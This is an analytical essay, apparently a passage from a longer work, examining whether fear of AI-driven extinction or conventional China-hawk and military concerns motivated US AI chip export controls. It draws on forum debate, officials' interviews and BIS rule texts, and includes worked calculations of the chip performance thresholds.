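*The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the EA Forum, summarised the rules within days of their announcement in October 2022, taking the details from Greg Allen's analysis. Its author could not tell whether the rules would raise or lower existential risk. Cutting trade might make war more likely, but delaying China's rise might make it less likely if the dangerous moment comes when one great power overtakes another.

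Readers were also split. One thought the controls would set Chinese AI back by a few years, which was good, but that the United States would lose the ability to use chips as leverage to press China for safety standards. That loss would matter more the later powerful AI arrived. Unlike a China hawk, the same reader thought it was probably better to lose Taiwan than to raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percent.

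Another reader asked for evidence that China's government cared less about the danger than America's did. Someone replied that OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading Western developers, at least took extinction seriously, so it was better for them to reach AGI first. The same person doubted that Biden himself thought or cared about the subject. Other readers expected the rules to make China redouble its efforts.

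Nobody in the discussion claimed credit for the policy. One commenter was impressed that "someone or some group" in government had thought it through. Another considered it very unlikely that fear of transformative AI had played even a partial role. A commenter named CSET as one of the two leading think tanks worried about existential risk from AI, which supports Davis's argument. But the same commenter regretted that the commission on AI had left existential risk out of its report, and Davis cites that report as evidence of longtermist influence.

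The forum discussion is decent evidence against a movement-wide campaign for the controls, since people who have campaigned for a policy don't usually respond to its adoption by asking whether it is good news. It doesn't rule out that a few well-placed members had pushed for the controls, because officials drafting a confidential rule would hardly have discussed it on a public forum.

Effective altruists were still arguing about this in late 2024. Some remembered CSET's early work as an effort to calm policymakers by showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than they feared. Others suspected that much of the movement's policy wing, unlike its ordinary members, had been hawkish for years, perhaps because seeming soft on China is politically damaging in Washington. Much of the disagreement is about whether a deal with China was ever possible. Those who think it wasn't believe there was little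 to lose from the controls.

### From who recommended the controls to why

People linked to effective altruism recommended the controls, and Davis's argument depends on inferring from this that existential risk was the reason. The recommendation alone cannot support that inference, because an ordinary security analyst would have recommended the controls too.

Some invented numbers show how little it proves. Suppose a CSET analyst is equally likely to be someone moved mainly by fear of extinction or an ordinary China hawk. Suppose also that 60 percent of those who fear extinction would recommend chip controls, since the rest expect a worse race, and that 80 percent of hawks would. Then the chance that an analyst who recommends the controls is moved by extinction is

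0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.43, or 43 percent.

The probability that concern about extinction motivated the analyst started at 50 percent. On these numbers, learning that the analyst recommended the controls lowers it slightly. Other numbers would raise it, but not by much unless hawks were reluctant to restrict chips.

The reasons people gave are better evidence, though advocates choose their arguments to suit their audience. Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, both at CSET, called for a new system of export controls to keep sensitive technology from authoritarian governments, citing national security and human rights. Wolf was assistant secretary for export administration from 2010 to 2017, so he probably did not need effective altruists to interest him in the subject. Buchanan, whom Davis counts among CSET's alumni, has said that the controls did not depend on assumptions about AGI.

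The best evidence for Davis's view is that Khan, in the Senate testimony that called for controls, also urged the United States to look for ways to work with China "to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom". Davis dismisses this as paradoxical, but it is natural from someone who wants an American lead and also fears that a race would harm safety. It would be odd from a simple China hawk. Matheny has said that it is hard to think of a topic more important than human survival.

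Some of the people who called for the controls probably worried about extinction, but that is far from showing that the worry persuaded anyone with the power to reject them. The former officials who described the internal debate to Chivvis and Hsia talked about winning a race to AGI, and Biden's own reason was even simpler.

### The case about the domestic safety rules

The accusation from the right fits Executive Order 14110 better, because the order covers models that evade human control, a concern that rivalry with China does little to explain.

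The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, from April 2024, cites people and money as evidence. The AI Safety Institute had just appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety, and the article says he put the chance of AI causing human extinction at "50/50". It also says that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and, with his wife, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, had met Biden after spending more than $50 million to help elect him. The article links Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Policy, whose draft bill would have let a new agency declare an emergency, seize model weights and halt advanced AI development.

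Christiano's appointment to run the institute's safety work shows that the government did not consider fear of extinction disqualifying for that job. But he arrived about six months after Biden signed the order, so his appointment can't explain why the order exists. The article includes no account of what Moskovitz and Biden discussed. The bill went far beyond anything in the order, and even The Federalist thought it unlikely to pass.

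The article's complaints, including those about the behaviour of Google's Gemini model, are also largely about censorship, which has little to do with extinction. It describes effective altruists as building a coalition of left-wing groups that each wanted power over AI for its own purposes. If so, fear of extinction was one of several motives.

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023 (TechCrunch, 2024), before Biden issued the order. In July 2024, he and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump, and Fortune (2024) reported that their three main arguments concerned taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. On a podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Andreessen read out the Republican promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order", and Horowitz called it a good plan.

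Andreessen made his best-known claim in November 2024, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about meetings with the administration that spring, which he called the most alarming he had ever attended. According to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he said officials planned "full government control" of a few large companies and told him not to bother with start-ups. He also recalled in 2024 that they said they would wrap two or three big companies "in a government cocoon", a remark that the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026) revived on 2 March 2026.

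OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings, TechCrunch reported. Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, the meetings took place months after Biden signed the order, so they might show what some officials wanted to do next. A government might also want to limit AI to a few companies that it controls either because it fears extinction or because it sees AI as a weapon to keep from rivals.

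Sacks comes closer to blaming the fear of extinction itself, though most of his claims date from after he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025, during a public quarrel between the White House and Anthropic, he said the United States was in an AI race and China was its chief competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that his colleague Sriram Krishnan described the effective altruism and AI safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left, angry about losing influence. On 3 November 2025, a16z's page for *David Sacks* (2025), his conversation with Andreessen and Horowitz, advertised an exposé of the "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were using.

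A week later, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. He also cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

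Sacks's two November claims point to different motives. Regulatory capture means that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. If they talk about catastrophe for that purpose, they are after money and use fear of extinction only to promote the regulation. Donors who spend a fortune on sincere warnings about extinction have a different motive. Both motives could have been at work, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

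Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", and said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' money explains little of the gap in the polls.

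Adelstein also said that a risk can't be dismissed just because some wealthy people consider it serious. That is true, but a donor can be right about a danger and still have bought influence over policy. To show that donors did so under Biden, Sacks would need to connect their money to the people who wrote the 2023 order, and the donations and polls he cited do not make that connection.

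## The case that fear of China reaching AGI first joined the two motives

According to the combined explanation, a handful of future officials had concluded by 2020 that AI would become far more powerful, perhaps within years, as long as developers kept adding computing power. That belief set the scope of the chip controls, and it made the officials fear both a Chinese lead and unsafe systems.

An official could accept the forecast and share only one of the two worries, though, so the explanation needs evidence of both.

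### What the scaling research showed

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal came in 2020, in a paper by Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic. They were then at OpenAI, and the paper was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It measured how language models improve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the compute used in training. The yardstick was "loss", a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over a more than ten-million-fold range. For compute, provided that the model and its data grow to match, the relationship was roughly

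loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. Reducing it by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase in compute. The returns diminish steeply, but the curve showed no sign of flattening, and a developer could estimate the improvement before paying for it.

In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with much the same design as its predecessor but more than a hundred times the size. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without further training for each task. Getting better at predicting words therefore seemed to give a model useful abilities. Buchanan said the two results together gave him and others who were about to join the administration "conviction about the importance of computing power". That summer he argued in Foreign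 Affairs that the United States should worry about compute rather than data.

Neither result established that AGI was near. Anyone basing a China policy on these results had to assume that lower loss would keep producing new abilities, and that those abilities would matter in war, espionage and business.

With those assumptions, the formula leads to chips fairly directly. Each equal step forward needs ten times the compute of the last, so the leading developers must keep buying chips in ever larger numbers, and a country that cannot buy them falls behind. Suppose American developers quadruple their compute every year and Chinese developers always have a tenth as much. China then reaches each level of performance later by

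log 10 / log 4 = 1.7 years.

If China's compute stopped growing, the delay would lengthen by a year every year. McGuire described similar thinking behind the controls to the Council on Foreign Relations. He called it "boiling the frog" because the restrictions would hurt little at first and more as training a leading model came to need more chips. He says this is why DeepSeek's success in January 2025 did not surprise him, since a well-funded team could still build a good model with fairly few chips at that stage.

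The calculation leaves out every way of improving AI other than adding compute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technologist who rejects the idea of a race, argues that better memory techniques, different training data and other refinements have recently brought larger gains than scaling. McGuire concedes that Chinese companies can distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and that they have more to learn as the American models improve. Both the refinements and distillation make a lead harder to keep, but they are weaker objections to the officials' reasoning in 2021, when the scaling results were the best evidence available and most of these refinements had not yet been made.

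### What former officials say they expected

McGuire says the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that AI would get "really good really fast". He says he and his colleagues expected AI to handle wartime logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders and pilot weapons, and thought whoever had the better AI would have an advantage in cyberspace. They also expected enormous economic benefits and a difficult economic transition. In every military example, the AI does what its owner wants, and the danger is that the owner might be China.

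He also denies that the policy depended on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first country to reach that point wins. His colleagues thought AI that fell short of AGI would still be extremely valuable if it matched people "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task".

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, gives AI itself a larger role. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he said that progress in language models had been "a big focus" when the chip export controls took effect in 2022. But he said the argument people understood most easily was that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He called that argument true, but said weapons work did not use enough chips for the controls to affect it much.

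Buchanan relies on the same weapons argument when he says the controls made sense without AGI. He and Chhabra can both be right, since a reason can be true without being important enough to justify a policy this broad. But by the account of Chhabra, one of the policy's main architects, officials led with the argument that other people would grasp, and the argument about AI mattered more to him.

Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, remembers a more conventional purpose. He told The Wire China in 2026 (*Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*) that his staff asked before any major control what they were trying to achieve, and that in this case the answer was to "slow down AI development for military applications in China". Estevez, who used to buy weapons for the Pentagon, wanted American forces never to enter a fair fight, and he compared selling China the best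 chips to telling it how to build better radar. This reason for the controls holds if AI is important to armies, even if it never becomes superhuman.

Former officials gave WIRED a similar mixture of reasons in August 2025. Some were thinking of AGI, some of specific dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and some of hypersonic missiles.

The people who made the policy agreed on the restriction without agreeing on how powerful AI would become. According to Chivvis and Hsia, some staff saw chips as essential to winning a race to AGI. Those staff did not have to persuade Estevez of that, because he already believed AI would matter a great deal in war, which was enough reason to support the restriction.

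Two of these witnesses, Chhabra and Buchanan, have since taken work with Anthropic, which campaigns for strong chip controls. Chhabra is its head of national security policy, and Buchanan does some advising for it and for other AI companies. These jobs don't make their accounts false, but Buchanan's 2020 article is better evidence than anything he says now, because he published it before he had a policy to defend.

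### Sullivan's four categories

Sullivan matters more than his staff here because he could have stopped the policy. In August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he sorted the risks and opportunities of AI into four groups:

- **Security.** Terrorists or criminals might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a rival state might gain "wonder weapons" or some other military advantage.
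- **Economics.** AI might destroy jobs and concentrate wealth and power, though it might also raise productivity.
- **Society.** Misinformation and alienation are the risks, and better access to teachers and doctors is among the benefits.
- **Existential questions.** AI might bring catastrophe or something close to paradise.

The podcast's published summary gives the fourth category as "technology", but in the transcript Sullivan says "existential".

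Sullivan put existential questions aside as "too imponderable at the moment" and said he was concentrating on the other three. When his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that Sullivan took the danger less seriously than he did, Sullivan replied that he took it seriously but felt less equipped to address it. He thought work on nearer problems would build the skills to deal with uncontrollable AI later. He had read *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself, and sent it to many people to ask whether it was right.

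Sullivan treated the arrival of very powerful AI within a few years as a real possibility to plan for, not a certainty, and he says he already took it very seriously in office. His account supports the first half of the combined explanation, the forecast. It gives much less support to the idea that fear of losing control shaped his decisions, because he says he had no good policy for addressing that fear.

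The Situation Room exercise of 2022 fits this pattern. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026) reports that Sullivan brought several agencies together to work through how an AI arms race with China might go and how the government should respond. The scenarios included trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, but Sullivan revealed that the players assumed the export controls would continue and never considered that a future American government might relax them.

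If the exercise took place before November 2022, the official who ran it was taking AGI seriously before ChatGPT made it a common topic. But the exercise was about an arms race, and there is no public information on whether any scenario treated the AI itself as the adversary.

### A rival's advantage and AI beyond anyone's control

People who fear that China will gain a decisive strategic advantage imagine AI that obeys its owners, who use it to break into American networks, design weapons and dictate terms. People who fear losing control of AI care much less about whether the laboratory is in Beijing or San Francisco, because they imagine AI that doesn't work as intended.

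The first fear depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. If its capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, which is useful but hardly decisive. If AI begins to improve itself and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable, so people who expect a sudden take-off care a lot about being a few months ahead. Mallaby recalls the head of a major AI laboratory telling him that leaks in the controls didn't matter, because slowing China for three or four years would be enough and then "we're done".

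McGuire's colleagues wanted a lead under either assumption, so they had less reason to treat the contest as having a finish line. Sullivan endorsed only a defensive goal. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted to make sure no other country got so far ahead that it could threaten the United States and "there's nothing we can do about it". When Labenz asked whether world stability would require both countries to stop pursuing dominance, Sullivan declined to commit himself and said some ambiguity was safer for now.

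The two fears lead to the same policy in some cases and opposite ones in others:

| Policy | Someone who fears a decisive Chinese lead | Someone who fears AI beyond anyone's control |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China advanced chips | For | Divided: fewer developers near the frontier, but a more bitter race |
| Protect model weights from theft | For | For, since thieves may remove safeguards |
| Test American models for signs of escaping control | For, if testing is quick | For, even if testing is slow |
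| Bring the newest models into the military quickly | For | Wary |
| Agree with China to limit the most powerful systems | Against, unless cheating is easy to detect | For, if the agreement would hold |

The sharpest conflict is over delay, as in Bostrom's example of a developer that pauses for safety work. Suppose the pause would lower the chance of losing control by an amount s, with a chance r that China overtakes in the meantime. If losing control would do harm H and a decisive Chinese lead would do harm K, the pause is worthwhile when

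s × H > r × K.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would cut a developer's chance of losing control of AI by 6 percentage points but carry a 20 percent chance of China overtaking. If the two harms are equally bad, the developer should not pause. If chip controls reduce the chance of China overtaking to 3 percent, it should. The controls therefore make caution less risky, which gives someone who holds both fears a reason to support them that neither a pure hawk nor a pure safety advocate fully shares. This is the most coherent form of the combined explanation, and it predicts that people who hold both fears would want to use part of the lead for safety.

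Buchanan's statements about the purpose of the lead reflect both motives. He told ChinaTalk that the best defence of the controls was that they buy time, and that the country would get "zero points" if it failed to use it. He wanted soldiers and spies to use the time to adopt AI. He compared a country that neglected this to Britain and France, which invented the tank and then watched Germany work out how to fight with it. In a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he also described the AI Safety Institute as a way to prepare the next administration to manage the technology. He said the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office.

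Klein pressed Buchanan on why the administration had asked so little of AI companies if they were two or three years from building the most transformative technology in history. Buchanan answered that officials should understand what an action will do before they take it, and that the chip controls were unusual because they were clearly worth doing early.

That is a reasonable answer, but the administration was willing to act against China on a forecast it could not prove, while treating the same uncertainty as a reason for restraint at home. Officials may have had fewer legal powers over American companies and fewer good ideas for using them. The difference in treatment would also be expected if they feared a Chinese lead more than losing control of AI.

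They didn't see the two concerns as incompatible, however. The administration opened talks with China on AI risk while it was tightening the chip controls, and McGuire, who had rejected managing AI jointly, still hopes for narrower cooperation. His model is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States quietly cooperated with the Russians on these locks because each side was safer if thieves and rogue officers could not use the other's weapons. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan put the American lead at about six months in October 2026. That leaves little room for a pause, but he also warned against protecting the lead at the expense of safety.

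### Whether companies sold Washington the race

Sceptics think the race was largely a story that companies told for their own benefit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, traces the story to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to New Yorker reporting cited in the article, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

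Others profited more directly. The head of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, told Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and in 2022 the company won a $249 million defence deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 warning that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

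The article also argues that China was not racing to AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state project to build AGI would require gathering the country's compute in one place, which the government has not done. Some Chinese company heads say they want AGI, but Zhipu AI, a leading developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

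Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article still names two groups that the funder supported, CSET and the think tank RAND, among those that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking. This claim is more credible because a publication has little to gain by implicating its own backer.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Buchanan's interview with Klein and describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American companies in a race to AGI.

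The timing makes it hard to attribute the October 2022 controls to the companies' interest. Senior officials had approved the strategy in 2021, but Aschenbrenner's essay and the one in which Amodei proposed that democracies restrict their rivals' chips both appeared in 2024. The early examples, from 2017 and 2018, were requests for money or lighter regulation. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, fought the controls. Companies have used the race with China to argue for and against chip controls, for defence contracts and against safety laws, so the popularity of the race story alone cannot explain which policy the government chose.

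Industry also influenced the policy through OpenAI's scaling results. But the researchers published those results with data that others could check, so they were not just a sales pitch.

The evidence about China's intentions is relevant mainly to whether the policy was wise. Officials could have acted on the belief that China was racing to AGI even if it was wrong, and some didn't need that belief to support the policy. Estevez was concerned about military AI, and Chhabra thought it safe to assume that China's armed forces would get whatever its technology companies had. China's conduct in 2025 and 2026 is also a poor guide to what it would have done without the controls, which are partly responsible for its shortage of advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains in the same article that committing all their resources to scaling would make little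 sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer advanced chips and less money.

The sceptics' case is stronger for the later Biden years. Transformer says that after ChatGPT appeared, key officials became more worried about AGI and came to believe that it was near, would come suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. By then the companies were promoting the same ideas in Washington. Sullivan also says that language models changed how he and his colleagues thought about which technologies to restrict.

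The article wrongly says that the October 2022 controls covered model weights, an error that bears on this timing. Those controls restricted only chips and chipmaking equipment, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes, and controls on weights came with the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. A government might restrict chips with missiles, codebreaking or AI in mind, but if it restricts the weights of the most advanced models, it has decided that a finished AI system is itself a strategic asset. The Biden administration put that view into an export rule only in its last week.

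## What the export-control texts show

The AI Diffusion Framework was the last of the Biden administration's four main rounds of export rules on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published all of them in the Federal Register. Each rule begins with a preamble explaining why BIS is acting, followed by legal amendments that specify which goods need a licence and for which countries. The amendments can reveal more about officials' motives than the public justification in the preambles, because officials had discretion over where to set the limits.

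### The dangers BIS named

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the October 2022 controls as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that China was using AI to track its own citizens. The preamble does not mention AGI, loss of control or extinction.

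Much of the supporting evidence predates the current interest in AI. BIS believed that a Chinese military university had used American processors to build two supercomputers for work on nuclear explosions. It also quoted an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputer centres and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

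AI was more central to the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS now wrote that "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, could help China design weapons of mass destruction, run unmanned combat systems, recognise targets and carry out cyberattacks. The heading of one part of the rule gives the aim "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled".

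BIS also answered 43 public comments on the first rule, and one exchange comes close to the language of AI safety. A supporter of the controls warned that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and become "a threat to the world at large". BIS's full reply was "BIS agrees." But the commenter was worried about the wrong people getting AI rather than about humans losing control of it.

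In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed a new package of controls at China's chip industry as a whole. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a decades-long Chinese effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which BIS linked to China's goal of a world-class military by 2049. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the package covered 24 types of equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

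That rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS justified this by citing a danger it had not raised in 2022, that AI could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. It gave an example the next month in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give an amateur step-by-step protocols and troubleshooting help. Many people in AI safety share this worry, but so do career nonproliferation officials who have no interest in runaway AI.

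| Rule | Countries it restricted | Dangers BIS named | AGI, loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China | Military modernisation, nuclear and missile design, surveillance | None in the preamble |
| October 2023 | China and other countries under American arms embargoes; licences also for countries that might pass chips on | The same, plus advanced models used in warfare and cyberattacks | None in BIS's account of its reasons |
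| December 2024 | Mainly China | A self-sufficient Chinese chip industry, surveillance, cyberattacks, amateurs making weapons of mass destruction | None in the background section |
| January 2025 | The whole world, with exemptions for 18 allies | Military use, surveillance, cyberattacks, amateurs making weapons of mass destruction | None in the opening account of risks |

### What the law lets BIS say

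The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limited the reasons BIS could give for these rules. It requires BIS to control goods that could serve military programmes threatening the United States or its allies, spread weapons, or undermine American foreign policy, which includes the protection of human rights. Surveillance falls under human rights, but the Act has no separate category for AI that escapes its makers' control.

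The 2022 rule on American engineers illustrates how the law shapes the stated reasons for export controls. BIS has broad power over goods, software and technology, but its power over what Americans themselves do is narrower and mostly concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. The rule required Americans to get a licence before servicing certain machines in advanced Chinese chip factories, even machines outside American export jurisdiction. To justify this under its narrower power, BIS had to connect the factories to weapons. It argued that advanced chips could contribute to nuclear and missile programmes, and that China blurs the line between civilian and military industry so much that an engineer cannot tell which chips will end up in those programmes.

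After a commenter questioned the wording, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that in some cases the work might have nothing to do with such weapons. An American who thought their work was unrelated could explain that in the licence application. So that part of the rule mentions such weapons partly because the statute requires it.

The rules don't mention losing control of AI, but that hardly helps to choose between the two explanations. A drafter who feared losing control could have tried to present it as a threat to national security. By late 2023 there was a precedent, since Executive Order 14110 had treated the ability to evade human control as a mark of a dangerous model. But this would have added a new and contestable argument to a rule already justified by accepted ones. Suppose one in ten drafters with this fear would have insisted on mentioning it. The other nine would have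 written the same text as a China hawk.

The military reasons warrant the same caution, because BIS would have given them whether they motivated the drafters or only satisfied the statute. Chhabra has also said that officials led with the weapons argument because people understood it easily.

Congress also made it easy to present economic rivalry as a security matter. BIS cites the act's finding that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. When a commenter objected that the 2022 controls went against American support for free trade, BIS answered that the controls were not "protective trade measures". Even so, an official who mainly wanted American companies to stay ahead could have relied on the finding about leadership.

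However, the law did not specify how fast a chip had to be before it needed a licence, so the technical limits BIS set are better evidence of what officials wanted to stop.

### How the limits caught the A100 but missed the H20

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it passed two tests:

1. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
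2. Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. AI models train well with short, imprecise numbers of 16 or even 8 bits, while simulating a nuclear explosion usually takes 64.

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip launched in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second by the company's own specifications. Its score is

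16 × 312 = 4,992.

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the score is the same. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore such figures. The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip met both thresholds and needed a licence.

Nvidia then made the A800 for China, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The score was still 4,992, but the chip no longer met the first test, so Nvidia could sell it freely.

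BIS counted link speed because the chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave processors waiting. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less, and cutting link speed by one-third did not make the A800 a poor training chip. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that some chips outside its limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

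The October 2023 rule dropped the link test for these chips. (One of BIS's replies to commenters states that the test remains, but it is missing from the new entry on the control list.) BIS replaced the old limits with two measures:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

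The formula begins with a 2 because the industry counts one multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. For both the A100 and the A800, the total is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as the old score. The area in the second formula includes only the parts of the chip made with three-dimensional transistors.

A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a total from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could send these lower-tier chips to China without a licence if they notified BIS in advance and it did not object within 25 days.

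The A800's total alone was high enough to require a licence. BIS added density to stop customers from getting around the rule by buying "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia had cut the A800 in half, each half would have had a total of 2,496, well under 4,800, and a customer could have bought two. But the area would also have halved, from 826 to 413 square millimetres, so the density would have stayed at 6.0 and each half would have needed a licence.

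Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both limits because it was large and slow. It reportedly performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has an area of about 814 square millimetres. Its total is therefore 16 × 148 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The lower tier would have applied at a total of 2,400, so if the chip had been 2 percent faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping it.

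| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence or notice |

The 2023 rule made it expensive for China to build up computing power with permitted chips, but a Chinese company could buy as many as it could afford and Nvidia would sell. On BIS's measure, matching one A100 takes about 2.1 H20s, which use more than twice as much silicon. The two measures also ignore memory. The H20's memory is about twice as fast as the best A100's, which is very useful for running a finished model because the processor often has to wait for data. The memory controls of December 2024 made it harder for China to build such chips itself, but they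 did not cover memory already inside a finished Nvidia chip.

These numbers show that BIS was mainly interested in AI. At 64 bits, the precision used for nuclear simulation, the A100 does only 19.5 trillion operations a second, for a score of 1,248. That is about a quarter of the 2022 limit, so the chip was controlled because of its speed at AI arithmetic. Some chips built for scientific work also exceeded the limit, but BIS had a separate rule for weapons laboratories. It required a licence for parts going into any Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s would qualify if they were housed in a room roughly 65 feet square with a ten-foot ceiling.

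One commenter argued that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons need advanced chips. This is a fair defense of the supercomputer rule, but it explains much less about the limits on AI chips, which BIS tightened again in 2023 because Chinese companies could still train good models.

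The limits therefore support what Chhabra and McGuire say about the importance of AI in their thinking, but don't show why AI mattered so much to the people who set them. Officials would have measured chips in much the same way whether they wanted to keep China's army behind, help America reach AGI first, or limit the number of places capable of training dangerous models.

### Whom the controls bound

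A company in California could buy any number of A100s and train whatever it liked, but export law gives BIS no power over ordinary sales inside the United States, so the lack of domestic limits does not rule out concern about uncontrollable AI. BIS's treatment of other foreign countries is better evidence of its aims. In 2022 it could have required licences for the same chips in London, Abu Dhabi or Singapore, but it required them only for China. That choice would be strange if the aim had been to limit how many developers could train the most powerful models.

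In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through them. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. For the added countries that were not under an arms embargo, BIS planned to approve most applications unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. A Saudi company could therefore expect to get chips to train its own frontier model.

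The controls on chipmaking equipment also look like part of a long industrial contest. The 2022 rule covered Chinese factories making advanced processors and those making certain memory chips, including NAND flash, the storage in phones and laptops. Flash storage has little effect on who can train the best AI model. In December 2024 BIS complained that China was shaping its chip industry to its own benefit and to the detriment of the "technology leadership of the United States and its allies".

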